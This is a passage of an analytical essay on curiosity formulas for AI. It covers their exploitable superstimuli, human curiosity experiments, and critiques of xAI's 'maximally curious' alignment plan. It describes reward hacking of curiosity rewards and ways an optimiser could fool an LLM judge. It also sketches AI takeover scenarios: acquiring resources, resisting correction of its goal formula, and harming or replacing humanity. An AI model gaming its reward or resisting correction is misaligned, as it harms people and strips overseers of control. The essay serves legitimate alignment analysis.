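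A milder version would give no reward for progress from any source the agent built. The agent could then persuade someone else to build the device, or two agents could build devices for each other. This version would also deny reward for much of experimental physics, since physicists build particle colliders to learn from the collisions.

**Forbidding control of the source.** The strictest fix counts only data that the agent cannot influence, directly or through others. This excludes objects the agent hires others to build, but an agent that can choose where to look could still tune in to any broadcaster that sends encrypted data and releases the keys later. If choosing where to look also counts as influence, curiosity can no longer guide the agent's choices.

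In an earlier repair, Pathak and colleagues made their agent ignore whatever it could not affect, which would have excluded the moons of Jupiter. Forbidding control has the opposite drawback. It keeps the moons but excludes laboratory experiments, and also juggling, which Schmidhuber gives as an example of the pleasure of learning.

A simple robot with no access to ciphers needs none of these changes. For a more capable agent, counting help with other data seems the most promising, because it blocks the basic device and its main drawback is that it undervalues isolated puzzles. But it needs a measure of how different two subjects are, and neither program length nor running time provides one.

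### Forgetting and relearning

The forget-and-relearn loophole opens when a designer sets negative rewards to zero. Unlike the encrypted stream, it does not need a constant supply of new data, or any new data at all. The following example is again an inference from the definition.

Suppose an agent has stored a million digits of pi as a 2,000-bit program. It prints the digits into its memory and deletes the program, which makes its description 998,000 bits longer. Then it finds the program again and saves 998,000 bits. If the description has length ℓ₀ at the start, ℓ₁ after forgetting and ℓ₂ after relearning, the total reward is

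$$(\ell_0-\ell_1)+(\ell_1-\ell_2)=\ell_0-\ell_2$$

The middle terms cancel however many steps the cycle has, and the agent ends where it began, so the total reward is zero. If the agent values later rewards less than earlier ones, the total is negative, because the loss comes before the gain.

With negative rewards set to zero, the agent keeps the 998,000 bits of reward even if it forgets what it learned. It can leave itself a note identifying the digits as those of pi, so that relearning takes less than a minute, and repeat the cycle forever. Its reward is no longer limited by the number of bits it observes, so on a fast enough computer this would yield more reward than the encrypted stream.

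Counting losses solves the problem only if the data stay fixed. An agent with limited memory may have to delete old observations, which lets it earn the same reward again. If it deletes the digits and then the program, no stored observation becomes harder to describe, so it incurs no loss. It can then look up the digits again, store all million bits, and rediscover the rule for a reward of 998,000. Schmidhuber's assumption that the agent keeps everything it has observed rules this out. A practical system that discards old data would have to remember enough of what it once knew to avoid rewarding itself twice for the same discovery.

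People do something similar when they reread a mystery after forgetting who did it, and they may enjoy it nearly as much as the first time. But few would deliberately forget the same fact every minute to relearn it.

### The staircase

An agent that follows Herrmann and Schmidhuber's advice works on whatever has produced a breakthrough most recently. An object could therefore keep the agent interested by yielding small discoveries just often enough. They don't construct such an object, but they cite a theorem by Vereshchagin and Shen from which we can infer that one exists. For every admissible curve of description length against search time, there are strings that follow it closely. When search time is measured in bits on the Busy Beaver scale, a curve is admissible if it never rises and its last drop comes at a time no greater than the length of the final description.

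Consider a staircase in which a million-bit description becomes 1,000 bits shorter after every 1,000 bits of search. After 400 drops, the search has reached 400,000 bits and the description has 600,000. If the staircase ends there, the theorem implies that roughly 2^200,000 strings or more follow it. (A staircase with these steps could have at most 500 drops, because the search time and the description length would then both be 500,000 bits.)

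The last breakthrough is never more than 1,000 bits in the past, so an agent that looks for recent progress will prefer the staircase to any object that has stagnated for longer. But just before each drop, the forecast chance of another drop falls to around 2^−1000. Narrower steps would keep the forecast higher, but the theorem and the forecast are both accurate only to within an unspecified multiple of about 20 bits, so the theorem can't guarantee steps narrow enough to keep the forecast high throughout.

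Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that although every valid curve has strings that follow it, some of these strings are rare under their priors. This rarity is a good answer for an agent that takes objects as they come, but not if someone chooses the object to hold the agent's attention.

Most drops in this staircase would also take too long to reach by any feasible computation. The hash chain, though, already produces a staircase on a practical timescale. Suppose an observer has the chain's 4,000 recorded outputs, knows the rule, and replaces an output with the rule only after checking that the rule produces it. At ten million steps a second, she reaches another recorded output every 100 seconds and saves 256 bits each time. She can continue like this for four and a half days.

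An agent that maximised its reward would ignore the chain. If its senses took in 100,000 bits per second, as in Schmidhuber's estimate for the brain, the encrypted stream would give it about forty thousand times as much reward per second as the chain. The chain is more dangerous for an agent that relies on forecasts. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest judging objects such as living things and the weather by a long record of success. The chain would look even better by that standard, since it can produce thousands of successes at regular intervals. The forecast would be correct, because another 256 bits are coming, but each success only confirms a rule that the observer knew from the start.

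## What people find interesting, compared with the formulas

The superstimuli count against the formulas only if people find them dull. Experiments on human curiosity use less extreme objects, such as unfamiliar pictures and small guessing games, but they can still show which formula best predicts what people choose and whether people ever get stuck on something random.

### Fifty random pictures

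In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues built a maze with a region that works like a noisy television. Each of the maze's 58 places was a picture on a screen, with three disks below it that led to other pictures. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent people back to the start. The other fifty made up the random region. One disk on the fourth picture of the path led to one of the fifty at random. From there, two disks led to another of the fifty at random, and the third led back to the path.

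The analysis covers 57 people, who each had to find a goal five times. They knew the maze had three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the path led each person to the same one every time. The researchers set its value at random. It was worth 2 francs for 21 people, 3 for 19 and 4 for 17. The people who found 4 francs could gain nothing by looking further.

While searching for their first goal, participants learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more time in the random region. In later rounds, people searched longer if their goal was worth less. The 2-franc group had a good reason to search, but it searched as long in the last round as in the second, even though by then it could have worked out how the region was built. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region. Poor memory does not explain this, since 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path at the end.

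The researchers then compared four learning programs that differed only in what made them explore. Novelty drove the first, surprise the second and information gain the third. The fourth explored only because its initial estimates of finding money were high. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes novelty from surprise with a sequence that repeats AAAB forever. B is more novel than A because it is rarer, but neither letter surprises anyone who knows the pattern.

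Novelty fitted most participants best, and information gain came second. The novelty-seeking program also came closest to the participants on 43 summary statistics. It predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

Novelty keeps drawing people back to the random region because its pictures stay comparatively rare however long someone explores. If she spends half her time there, each of its fifty pictures makes up 1% of what she sees, while each of the other eight makes up about 6%. Information gain, by contrast, would fade as she learned that all fifty were equally likely.

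So people can behave a little like the artificial agents that get stuck watching a noisy television. But these participants were choosing between recognisable pictures, which is more like changing channels than watching static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to scrolling through social media. The participants were also looking for money, and the researchers warn that people may explore differently without a goal. They regard their program, which has about thirty adjustable parameters, as a summary of thousands of choices and do not claim it describes what happens in the mind.

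### Gold, rocks and a bandit

Another approach is to ask people how curious they are. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo showed people fifty digs in two mines. Each dig produced either gold or rocks, and participants knew that on 30% of digs a bandit stole any gold and left rocks. After every dig, they rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened. The first experiment had 101 participants. The second had 99 and used sequences of digs that earlier players had chosen.

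The researchers calculated what an ideal learner would believe after each dig and compared several quantities with the ratings. They measured surprise as the distance between the result and what the learner expected, with one version that allowed for the bandit and one that ignored him. They also calculated how unsure the learner was about the mine's quality, and how much she would expect to learn about the bandit and about the mine if someone told her whether the bandit had come.

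| Quantity | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, allowing for the bandit | 0.1% | 5%, in the wrong direction |
| Surprise, ignoring the bandit | 15% | 8% |
| Uncertainty about the mine | 3% | 2% |
| Expected information about the bandit | 16% | 27% |
| Expected information about the mine | 31% | 22% |

*Share of the variation in curiosity that each quantity explains on its own.*

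The two kinds of expected information together explained 32.5% of the variation in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Adding surprise and uncertainty raised this only to 33% and 31%, so expected information gain was clearly a better predictor than surprise in these experiments.

However, part of that advantage may come from the question, because gold proves that the bandit did not intervene. Suppose that without the bandit, a good mine would yield gold 70% of the time and a poor one 30%. To someone who knows this, gold from the poor mine is the most surprising result, since it happens on only 21% of digs there, but it answers the question completely. Rocks from either mine leave almost a full bit of doubt about the bandit. Someone who is simply not curious about a question that has already been answered would therefore seem to follow information gain. This would also explain why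 more surprise went with less curiosity in the second experiment.

Liquin and colleagues add that they could not vary the quantities independently, and that participants had no way to satisfy their curiosity. But other work also links curiosity to expected learning. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites Janet Metcalfe's suggestion that people become curious when they feel they are on the verge of learning something. The same study found that the effort people expected to spend had no effect on their curiosity. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people seek the fastest progress, because under such a theory an answer that takes twice as long to get should be about half as attractive.

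### Choosing what to practise

To test learning progress, researchers need tasks that people can get better at. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played a game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. Three families each had a rule linking a monster's looks to its food, and the rules ranged from easy to hard. In the fourth family, the answer was random.

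Everyone first tried each family fifteen times and then had 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible for a test at the end, and told the other 186 to play whatever they liked.

| Family | Time spent by people preparing for a test | Time spent by people free to play |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 21% | 33% |
| Simple rule with a distracting feature | 19% | 21% |
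| Rule that combines two features | 23% | 22% |
| Random answers | 37% | 23% |

The people preparing for a test spent about 92 of their 250 turns on the family that nobody could learn. They may have been practising what they kept getting wrong, rather than seeking prediction error, because they expected a test and had no way of knowing that the answers were random. Luck can also look like progress. A player who gets five of ten random guesses right, and then seven of the next ten, has improved by 20 percentage points without learning anything.

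To find out what drove individual choices, Ten and colleagues fitted models that used the player's recent share of correct answers in each family and the change in that share, which is learning progress. The best models included learning progress. Players also used the share itself, mainly to avoid easy families. The people who learned most chose a medium level of challenge, and those who chose the hardest family most of the time learned less. Among the people free to play as they liked, 52 still mastered all three rules, compared with 88 of those preparing for a test.

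In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) removed the test and offered no rewards. Their 55 participants played hide-and-seek with three characters who reappeared at different points behind a hedge. Each character had a favourite spot, but some strayed further from it and some changed favourites more often. Participants could switch to another character at any time.

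Poli and colleagues measured progress as the fall in an ideal learner's error from one turn to the next. The more progress there was, the more likely people were to stay with a character, but the character's novelty had no significant effect on when they left. The researchers conclude that progress and novelty both guide exploration overall, and that people avoid extreme uncertainty. They contrast these findings with an earlier study of 64 games, in which people's reports of their own progress did not predict what they played next.

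Comparing two successive errors is a crude measure of learning, though. A learner who already knows a character's favourite spot perfectly will still make a smaller error than on the previous turn about half the time. People may have stayed because their last guess went well, whether or not they were learning.

The sign of learning progress is also disputed. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a large change in error should attract a learner whether it is a rise or a fall. This could help in the hiding game. When a character moves to a new spot, errors jump and progress is negative, so under the usual formula the learner leaves just when there is something new to learn. But if she compares single errors, the absolute difference is positive on nearly every turn, even for pure noise, so the absolute value works only if she first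 averages her errors over many turns. *The Curious U* points out that the theory of learning progress does not specify how a brain would calculate it, and that several quite different methods would qualify.

### Infants and moderate surprise

People seem to prefer moderate surprise even as infants, before they can follow instructions. In two experiments, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed sequences of events to infants aged seven and eight months and recorded when the infants looked away. They used an ideal learner model to calculate the probability of each event given the events before it. In both experiments, the infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising under this model.

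This rules out both simple surprise-seeking and simple surprise avoidance in these infants. The result resembles the hump-shaped formulas, but the hump here depends on both the object and what an observer could have learned so far. That difference matters for the tape that is half zeros and half coin flips, which scored highest on the hump. Its average compressibility is moderate, but no part of it is moderately surprising to an observer who expects long patterns, because she can predict the zeros almost perfectly and the coin flips not at all.

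A formula that rewards moderate surprise would still have a superstimulus. A machine could show pictures at random from a set just large enough to make each one moderately surprising. The surprise would never fade, and there would be nothing to learn. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants seek an intermediate rate of information, but a preference for learning would explain their result equally well, because moderately surprising events are often the ones a beginner can learn from.

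*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar preferences in children and adults. But *How infant-directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* describes a study by Addyman and Mareschal in which infants looked longer the more complex the sequences were. The two results are compatible if that study's sequences all lay on the rising side of the hump.

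The preferred level of complexity may also change as children grow. In *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, the number of edges in a photograph affected how long older infants looked at it, but not how long younger infants or toddlers did. Earlier studies had found that the upper limit of the complexity infants prefer rises with age. A single best level of complexity for all observers would not fit these results.

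### When to prefer the new and when the half-known

Novelty did best in the maze, expected information in the mines and learning progress in the monster game. These studies did not all compare the same formulas, which may explain part of the disagreement. In Dubey and Griffiths's view, the deeper reason is that the best thing to explore depends on how the environment is built.

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, assume that knowledge is useful when a situation comes up again. Let *p* be the probability that a particular thing will come up, *h* the number of times a person has met it, and *c* her confidence that she would respond correctly. Confidence grows quickly at first and then levels off:

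$$c = 1 - e^{-\gamma h}$$

where γ is how fast she learns about that thing. The value of everything she knows is the sum of *p* × *c* over all things. Her curiosity about one of them should be the amount by which another encounter would increase this value, which is the derivative with respect to *h*:

$$\Omega = p\,\gamma\,e^{-\gamma h}$$

If the past doesn't predict the future, *p* is the same for familiar and unfamiliar things. She is then most curious about things she has never encountered, and her curiosity about a thing falls with each encounter, as theories of novelty predict.

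If things she has met often are also more likely to return, so that *p* is proportional to *h*, then curiosity is proportional to *h*γe^(−γ*h*). This is zero at *h* = 0, rises to a peak at *h* = 1/γ and then falls. At the peak, her confidence is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. Things she has never met will probably not return, and she already knows the most familiar ones well, so the things she half knows are most worth learning about. For example, a resident of San Francisco has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, until she gets a job there.

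The formula also explains why people move on to harder tasks. After *h* encounters, curiosity is highest for things with a learning speed of γ = 1/*h*. When someone has encountered everything once, the most attractive things have γ = 1, but after ten encounters with each, the most attractive have γ = 0.1 and take much longer to learn.

Dubey and Griffiths tested the main prediction with forty trivia questions and usable data from 253 people. Participants first rated their confidence and curiosity for each question. They could then reveal any answer, but had to wait ten seconds for each one. Finally, they had to answer ten of the forty questions, earning 8 cents for each correct answer. One group knew that the questions they felt confident about were more likely to come up, while the other knew that the ten would be chosen at random.

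In both groups, the initial curiosity ratings peaked weakly at medium confidence. When people chose which answers to reveal, the first group again preferred questions they were moderately confident about, but the second preferred those they were least confident about. The same questions therefore produced either pattern, depending on what people expected to need.

A second experiment gave 209 people three games, in which they had to discover a sequence of one, three or six arrow keys. After four or eight guesses at each game, they had thirty guesses to practise before a paid round of one game. Those who started with four guesses spent most of their practice on the three-key game if all three games were equally likely to come up. People practised the six-key game most if they had started with eight guesses at each, or if they knew it had an 80% chance of coming up.

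Both experiments paid people for knowing the right things, so they may have measured sensible preparation for a test as much as curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths accept this, since they count all information-seeking as curiosity, whatever motivates it. A simulation without such payments also supports their general point. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six rewards for curious agents in many artificial environments. Information gain was usually best for discovering every place and learning an accurate map, while novelty was best for visiting all places equally often. Each reward's performance depended strongly on the environment, but combining information gain with novelty came close to the best result on all three goals. If human curiosity evolved to serve several such goals, a single formula need not fit every experiment.

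Under the usefulness formula, the agent correctly ignores a frame of static, which will almost certainly never return, so *p* is close to zero. It attends to the random table only if the table's cells are likely to come up again. But the formula has a superstimulus of its own, the PIN of a new bank card. The card's owner will need the PIN constantly, can learn it quickly and has never seen it before, so *p* and γ are high and *h* is zero. People want to know their PIN, but nobody would call it interesting.

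### Curiosity about something in particular

The owner of the bank card at least knows what she wants to find out. The same is true of much human curiosity, and Ady and colleagues argue that machine versions usually leave this out. They list five properties of specific curiosity:

- It is directed at a known unknown, something the learner knows she does not know.
- It stops when she gets the answer.
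- She voluntarily seeks out situations that will make her curious.
- It is temporary, and switches on and off.
- It supports coherent learning in the long term.

A reader who notices a dark stain on the wall in chapter two can form a rough idea of what she is missing, because she knows how walls get stained. This idea lets her recognise the answer when she finds it and plan how to look for it, such as by reading on or asking a friend who has finished the book. Ady and colleagues therefore separate the moment that induces curiosity from the moment that satisfies it. They built a simple agent that moves around a grid, where some locations make it curious about a target elsewhere. They then removed the properties one at a time to see how the agent's behaviour changed.

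Some of these properties fit an ordinary score. Information gain falls to zero once the learner has the answer, so an agent that maximises it will stop. An agent that plans ahead will return to the bookshop because it expects more information there. Compression progress rewards discoveries that connect with earlier experience, which covers at least part of coherent learning.

No single score for an object can express the property of being directed at a known unknown. Suppose the next page explains the stain, and another page gives an equally long and equally surprising account of the village's drainage. The two pages can provide the same number of bits, but only the first answers the reader's question. To distinguish them, the formula must take the question as an extra input and count only information about the stain. The score for information about the bandit did this, but the experimenters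 had supplied the question.

Curiosity can also switch on and off while the object and the observer's knowledge stay the same, which a score that depends only on those two things can't explain. A reader wondering about a stain may stop when the phone rings, although she knows as much as before. An account of specific curiosity therefore has to include which question the learner is considering now, and explain why she picked that one out of everything she does not know.

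### Asking a language model

Since people recognise interesting things more easily than they define them, another approach is to learn their judgement from examples. *OMNI* (2023) proposed this for systems that continually generate new tasks for an artificial agent. Such a system can measure which tasks the agent can learn, but many learnable tasks are trivial variations on old ones. OMNI therefore uses a language model to judge which of them are worth learning, on the assumption that a model trained on a huge amount of human writing has learned what people find interesting.

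*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended the idea to tasks that a language model writes itself, including the environment's code. The archive of earlier tasks soon becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the system shows it only a few related tasks when it writes a new one. The model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interesting, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. *OMNI-EPIC* compares this process to a researcher building on a few earlier papers, then checking the literature before publishing.

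Unlike any of the formulas, this kind of judge can treat some subjects as more important than others. It can rank a book on malaria above one on an invented card game because people write about the two differently. If someone described the seven test objects to it in words, it would very probably choose the book. If it received the raw bits instead, it would be no better than the formulas at distinguishing the digits of pi from noise.

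*A Matter of Interest* (Tenenbaum, Jamnik and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with ratings from two groups of people, one that had studied some mathematics at college and one that had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of the models broadly agreed with people, but most did not reproduce the spread of human ratings. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also corresponded only weakly to the reasons people chose. The models also wrote problems of their own, which were engaging once the researchers had removed the invalid ones.

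The spread of ratings matters because people disagree about what is interesting. If half of a group rates a problem 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, a judge that rates it 5 matches the group's average but no individual's rating. A system that relied on this judge might select problems that everyone finds acceptable over problems that some people love.

The weak match in reasons is more worrying for a search over unusual objects. Two judges can agree on ordinary problems for different reasons, because the features each relies on tend to occur together there. They will disagree when a search finds a problem with only one of those features. Similarly, a stickleback's response to red works well as long as the red things it meets are other sticklebacks.

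### Learning for itself

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to OMNI because even a perfect model of human judgement might be the wrong guide for a machine. A clear introduction to photosynthesis may fascinate a student but teach nothing to a language model that has already read a thousand like it. The model might learn more from a long table of chemical measurements that would bore the student. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that all general intelligences may eventually find the same things interesting, but see no reason to assume that today's language models are close to that point.

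The objection is strong if the aim is to help the machine improve, but it does not apply if the aim is to find things that people will enjoy or value, because human judgement is then the standard. OMNI also checks whether the agent can learn a task, so it does not rely on human taste alone.

A language model could in principle be curious itself, but Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current agents built on language models are not. These agents try many ideas, but mostly by sampling at random from a model whose weights stay fixed. In the paper, a system counts as curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and keeps what it has learned after the text it is working on is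 gone. To be curious in an open-ended sense, it must also choose its own questions.

A curious agent studying a new material works out what each hypothesis predicts for every possible experiment, then runs the experiment for which the predictions differ most usefully. A random explorer would instead list many hypotheses and test them in any order.

The condition that an agent must keep what it has learned is partly a matter of definition, since someone who forgets an afternoon's discoveries overnight may still have been curious that afternoon. Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents that chose informative experiments even though they used a frozen model that learned only from its current input. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether such learning could count as improving a model of the environment, but it would not meet their condition because it would disappear with the input.

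Amayuelas and colleagues make a more important criticism of what some systems predict. One training method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, gives a language model a bonus for responses that the model itself finds improbable. They object that this measures the model's own output and not anything about the world. Taken alone, the bonus would also have an obvious superstimulus, since few responses are less probable than a string of random words, and the model could generate this noise itself without needing a noisy television.

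### What an optimiser would show the judge

A language model that judges interest would be harder to fool with random words, because it can recognise gibberish. An optimiser would have to find something that the model would rate as worthwhile but that is not. The following prediction of what that might be is based on how OMNI and OMNI-EPIC work, not on an experiment.

The simplest trick is to change the story but not the task. One task might be to carry medicine across a flooded bridge, and the next to rescue a violin from a burning theatre. Both sound new, but if the code for each only requires the agent to take an object from one place to another, the agent learns nothing from the second. OMNI's check for learnability should catch this, since the agent would succeed at the second task immediately. OMNI-EPIC's judge also has the code, so it might detect that the two tasks are the same.

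A better trick gives the agent something arbitrary to learn each time. It must open the safe of a sunken submarine, then a pharaoh's tomb, then the control room of an abandoned observatory. Each has its own random combination, which the agent can find by trial and error and then memorise. The task counts as learnable because the agent fails at first and later succeeds. Each story is different and sounds worthwhile, and the code has no faults. But the agent learns only a list of random combinations that are useless anywhere else.

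A designer could tell the judge to reject arbitrary combinations, and a good language model would probably manage this for plain door codes. The optimiser could then produce tasks with the arbitrary part hidden in a recipe, a dance or the grammar of an invented language, where seemingly arbitrary details are often worth learning. A person who played these tasks would probably notice after a few dozen that nothing she learned was ever useful again. A judge that compares each new task with only a few similar ones, and plays none of them, is much less likely to detect this.

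## Curiosity as the goal of a powerful AI

A judge that picks useless practice tasks wastes computing time until someone notices and replaces it. Most flaws in the formulas have done no more harm than that. When Aslanides's surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch a random tile, they wasted a few hundred steps of simulation. They had no way to build another tile.

A powerful AI whose goal was to maximize a formula for curiosity could work out from the formula what a superstimulus looks like, without having to come across one, and then build as many as it liked. More devices, sensors and memory would all raise its score, so it would have a reason to acquire the materials and energy for them. It would also have a reason to stop people from correcting the formula, since an AI with a different formula would produce less of what the current formula rewards.

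### The xAI proposal

Elon Musk launched the company xAI in July 2023 with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, 2023). Two days later, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, 2023). He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. NBC San Diego reported that he preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

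The company now calls itself SpaceXAI. *Understand the Universe*, a page from its community team in Memphis, still uses the company's mission as its title and describes the chatbot Grok as designed to "maximize truth and objectivity". The page doesn't mention curiosity or the idea that humanity is interesting, though a page for local residents might leave out alignment anyway.

Musk still holds the theory, and he gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI must be curious to understand the universe, and that a curious AI would want to see what becomes of humanity. He called this a matter of probabilities. He doesn't expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, and The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* reports that he has no faith in those safeguards either.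 His plan therefore relies mainly on the AI's interest in people to protect them.

Musk did not define curiosity. When Patel asked how xAI would stop its models from cheating, Musk described training that tests designs against physical reality, and tools for tracing a model's mistakes. Neither measures curiosity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk's ideas about alignment "confused at best".

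We can write the argument as follows.

1. An AI trained to be maximally curious would find interesting roughly what curious people find interesting.
2. By that standard, a living humanity is worth more than anything else the AI could do with the same resources.
3. The AI would treat well whatever it finds interesting.
4. So it would preserve humanity and let it flourish.

### People, rocks and fruit flies

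Musk compares people with rocks. Patel objected that people might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than what a powerful AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and would destroy the information that humanity contains.

This answer has some merit. People use a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, so if one more robot adds almost nothing to a huge number of them, the AI loses almost nothing by sparing humanity. But the answer depends on diminishing returns, which some formulas don't have. The millionth block of an encrypted stream yields as much compression progress as the first. An AI that seeks such streams, and can keep adding sensors to watch them, has a use for all available matter.

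Scott Alexander replied to the original proposal three days after Musk's talk, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies are usually harmed as a result. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, probably crude ones if those take fewer resources. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but once they knew the result, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before drowning.

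When Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees through it, Musk replied that we have set up protected zones for them. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a summary of an October 2026 interview, attributes a similar picture to him, in which a superintelligence watches people from a distance as we watch chimpanzees in a reserve. But interest is only one reason people protect chimpanzees. Many also think that chimpanzees can suffer and that this matters. Researchers who found chimpanzees extremely interesting have kept them in laboratories.

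A good definition should also capture the intuition that interest fades with understanding. The better a formula captures this, the less lasting protection it gives to anything the AI can understand. Alexander imagines an AI that has studied human flourishing for a thousand years and starts to wonder about sentient lizard-people. Musk could reply that people keep changing and so never become fully predictable. That may be true, but an AI that wants people to stay unpredictable might fill their lives with upheaval.

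### What training would leave open

All of this assumes that the AI's curiosity resembles ours, and Alexander doubts that anyone could ensure that. Current training rewards some actions and discourages others, and many different goals would produce the same rewarded actions. Suppose the designers reward an AI whenever it does something that looks curious. It uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test. Alexander gives three goals it might have learned.

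- It wants to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the atoms that people find interesting. Once it is powerful enough, it empties the solar system, because then it can be certain it knows every fact about it.
- It is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It forbids people to have children, who would only make the world more complicated.
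- It seeks complexity as information theory defines it. Random noise is more complex than people, so it replaces people with noise.

He admits the last case is exaggerated, but wouldn't be surprised if most formal definitions of curiosity had a "curiosity-superstimulus" that people would find very boring.

Like the creature in the dark room, the first AI is rewarded for being certain, and destroying an object removes uncertainty about it as well as studying it would. An AI that seeks information gain has no such incentive, because it could learn nothing more from an empty solar system. It is rewarded for learning more facts, so arbitrary facts are its superstimulus. Two AIs that both "want to know everything" can therefore have opposite incentives, one to empty the solar system and the other to fill it with more to learn.

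### One planet under three formulas

We can make the disagreement more exact by asking what three AIs would do with the Earth. We infer the answers from the definitions, and they are not forecasts.

Suppose the first AI seeks surprise. If a book of 20,000 words has at most 400,000 bits of surprise, each word has at most about 20 bits on average, and someone speaking 150 words a minute produces at most about 50 bits a second. The small television from the maze shows 32,768 bits per frame, or about 819,000 bits a second at 25 frames a second. One screen of static therefore gives the AI at least as much surprise as about 16,000 people talking, and half a million screens would give it at least as much as all eight billion people talking.

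The second AI seeks information gain and has a separate hypothesis about every atom. A 70-kilogram person has about 7 × 10^27 atoms, roughly as many as 230 kilograms of sand. If each atom counts as one fact, the AI would learn about as much from the sand as from the person. Once it has recorded an arrangement, it can gain more information by shuffling the atoms at random and measuring them again.

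The third seeks compression progress, so it would build devices that encrypt streams and then reveal the keys. It might keep a few people, but only until it had found the regularities that were easy to find.

All three might have sent probes to Neptune during training, before they could make anything that scored higher. A designer could test for an interest in static, sand and ciphers, but not in superstimuli nobody has thought of.

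### Investigation as a means

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would become curious without any special training, since it has to explore in order to learn. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this confuses the work curiosity does with the human way of doing it. An AI needs to investigate things, but it doesn't need to enjoy that or value it for its own sake. It can estimate how much the information would help with its other goals. The usual name for this quantity is the value of information:

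$$\mathrm{VOI}=\sum_e \xi(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid a,e]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid a]$$

Here *a* is an action, *u* measures how well the outcome serves the agent's goals, and ξ(*e*) is the probability the agent assigns to observing *e*. Suppose an AI wants titanium and can mine only one of two hills. One contains 100 tonnes and the other none, and the AI has no idea which. Mining a hill at random yields 50 tonnes on average, while mining after a survey that identifies the right hill yields 100, so the survey is worth 50 tonnes. The survey provides only 1 bit of information, while the random table provides a million bits but is worth nothing to this AI.

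*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* answers the objection that nobody can calculate the value of an unexpected discovery, such as the treasure a curious person finds after digging up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason. It argues that an AI can learn from such cases how often investigations that look pointless lead to something valuable. The AI would then always check strange noises, and would dig up odd patches whenever digging takes little effort. It might even do this better than people, who are often bored by the mathematics of lightning but enjoy stories about Thor.

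For an AI that can calculate how useful new information would be, acquiring a taste for discovery would be like a person taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. Opening the door is useful for getting to the shop, but someone who loved it for its own sake might stand in the driveway opening and closing it all day. The door would be another superstimulus. An AI that noticed it had such a drive for discovery might replace the drive with the calculation.

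The same reasoning applies to boredom. An AI that wants only tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one over and over until the end of time. It would have explored as much as its goal required, and would know that people find the result dull.

MIRI's page treats the pure calculation as the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not a certain one. Language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. The argument also doesn't directly refute Musk, who wants to build curiosity in on purpose. But it weakens his inference that an AI with a mission to understand the universe would stay interested in humanity. Such an AI could stop studying people once they no longer helped it explain everything else.

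There is a good case that some built-in curiosity is necessary for learning. A beginner can't calculate the value of information because it doesn't yet know even roughly what is useful. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, so an agent rewarded only for points has almost nothing to learn from. A bonus for exploring gives it something to learn from. Designers will probably keep adding such bonuses because training works better with them, but the bonus may become unnecessary once the agent can plan. It can then explore when that helps it reach its goals, just as a strong chess player protects pawns when that helps to win.

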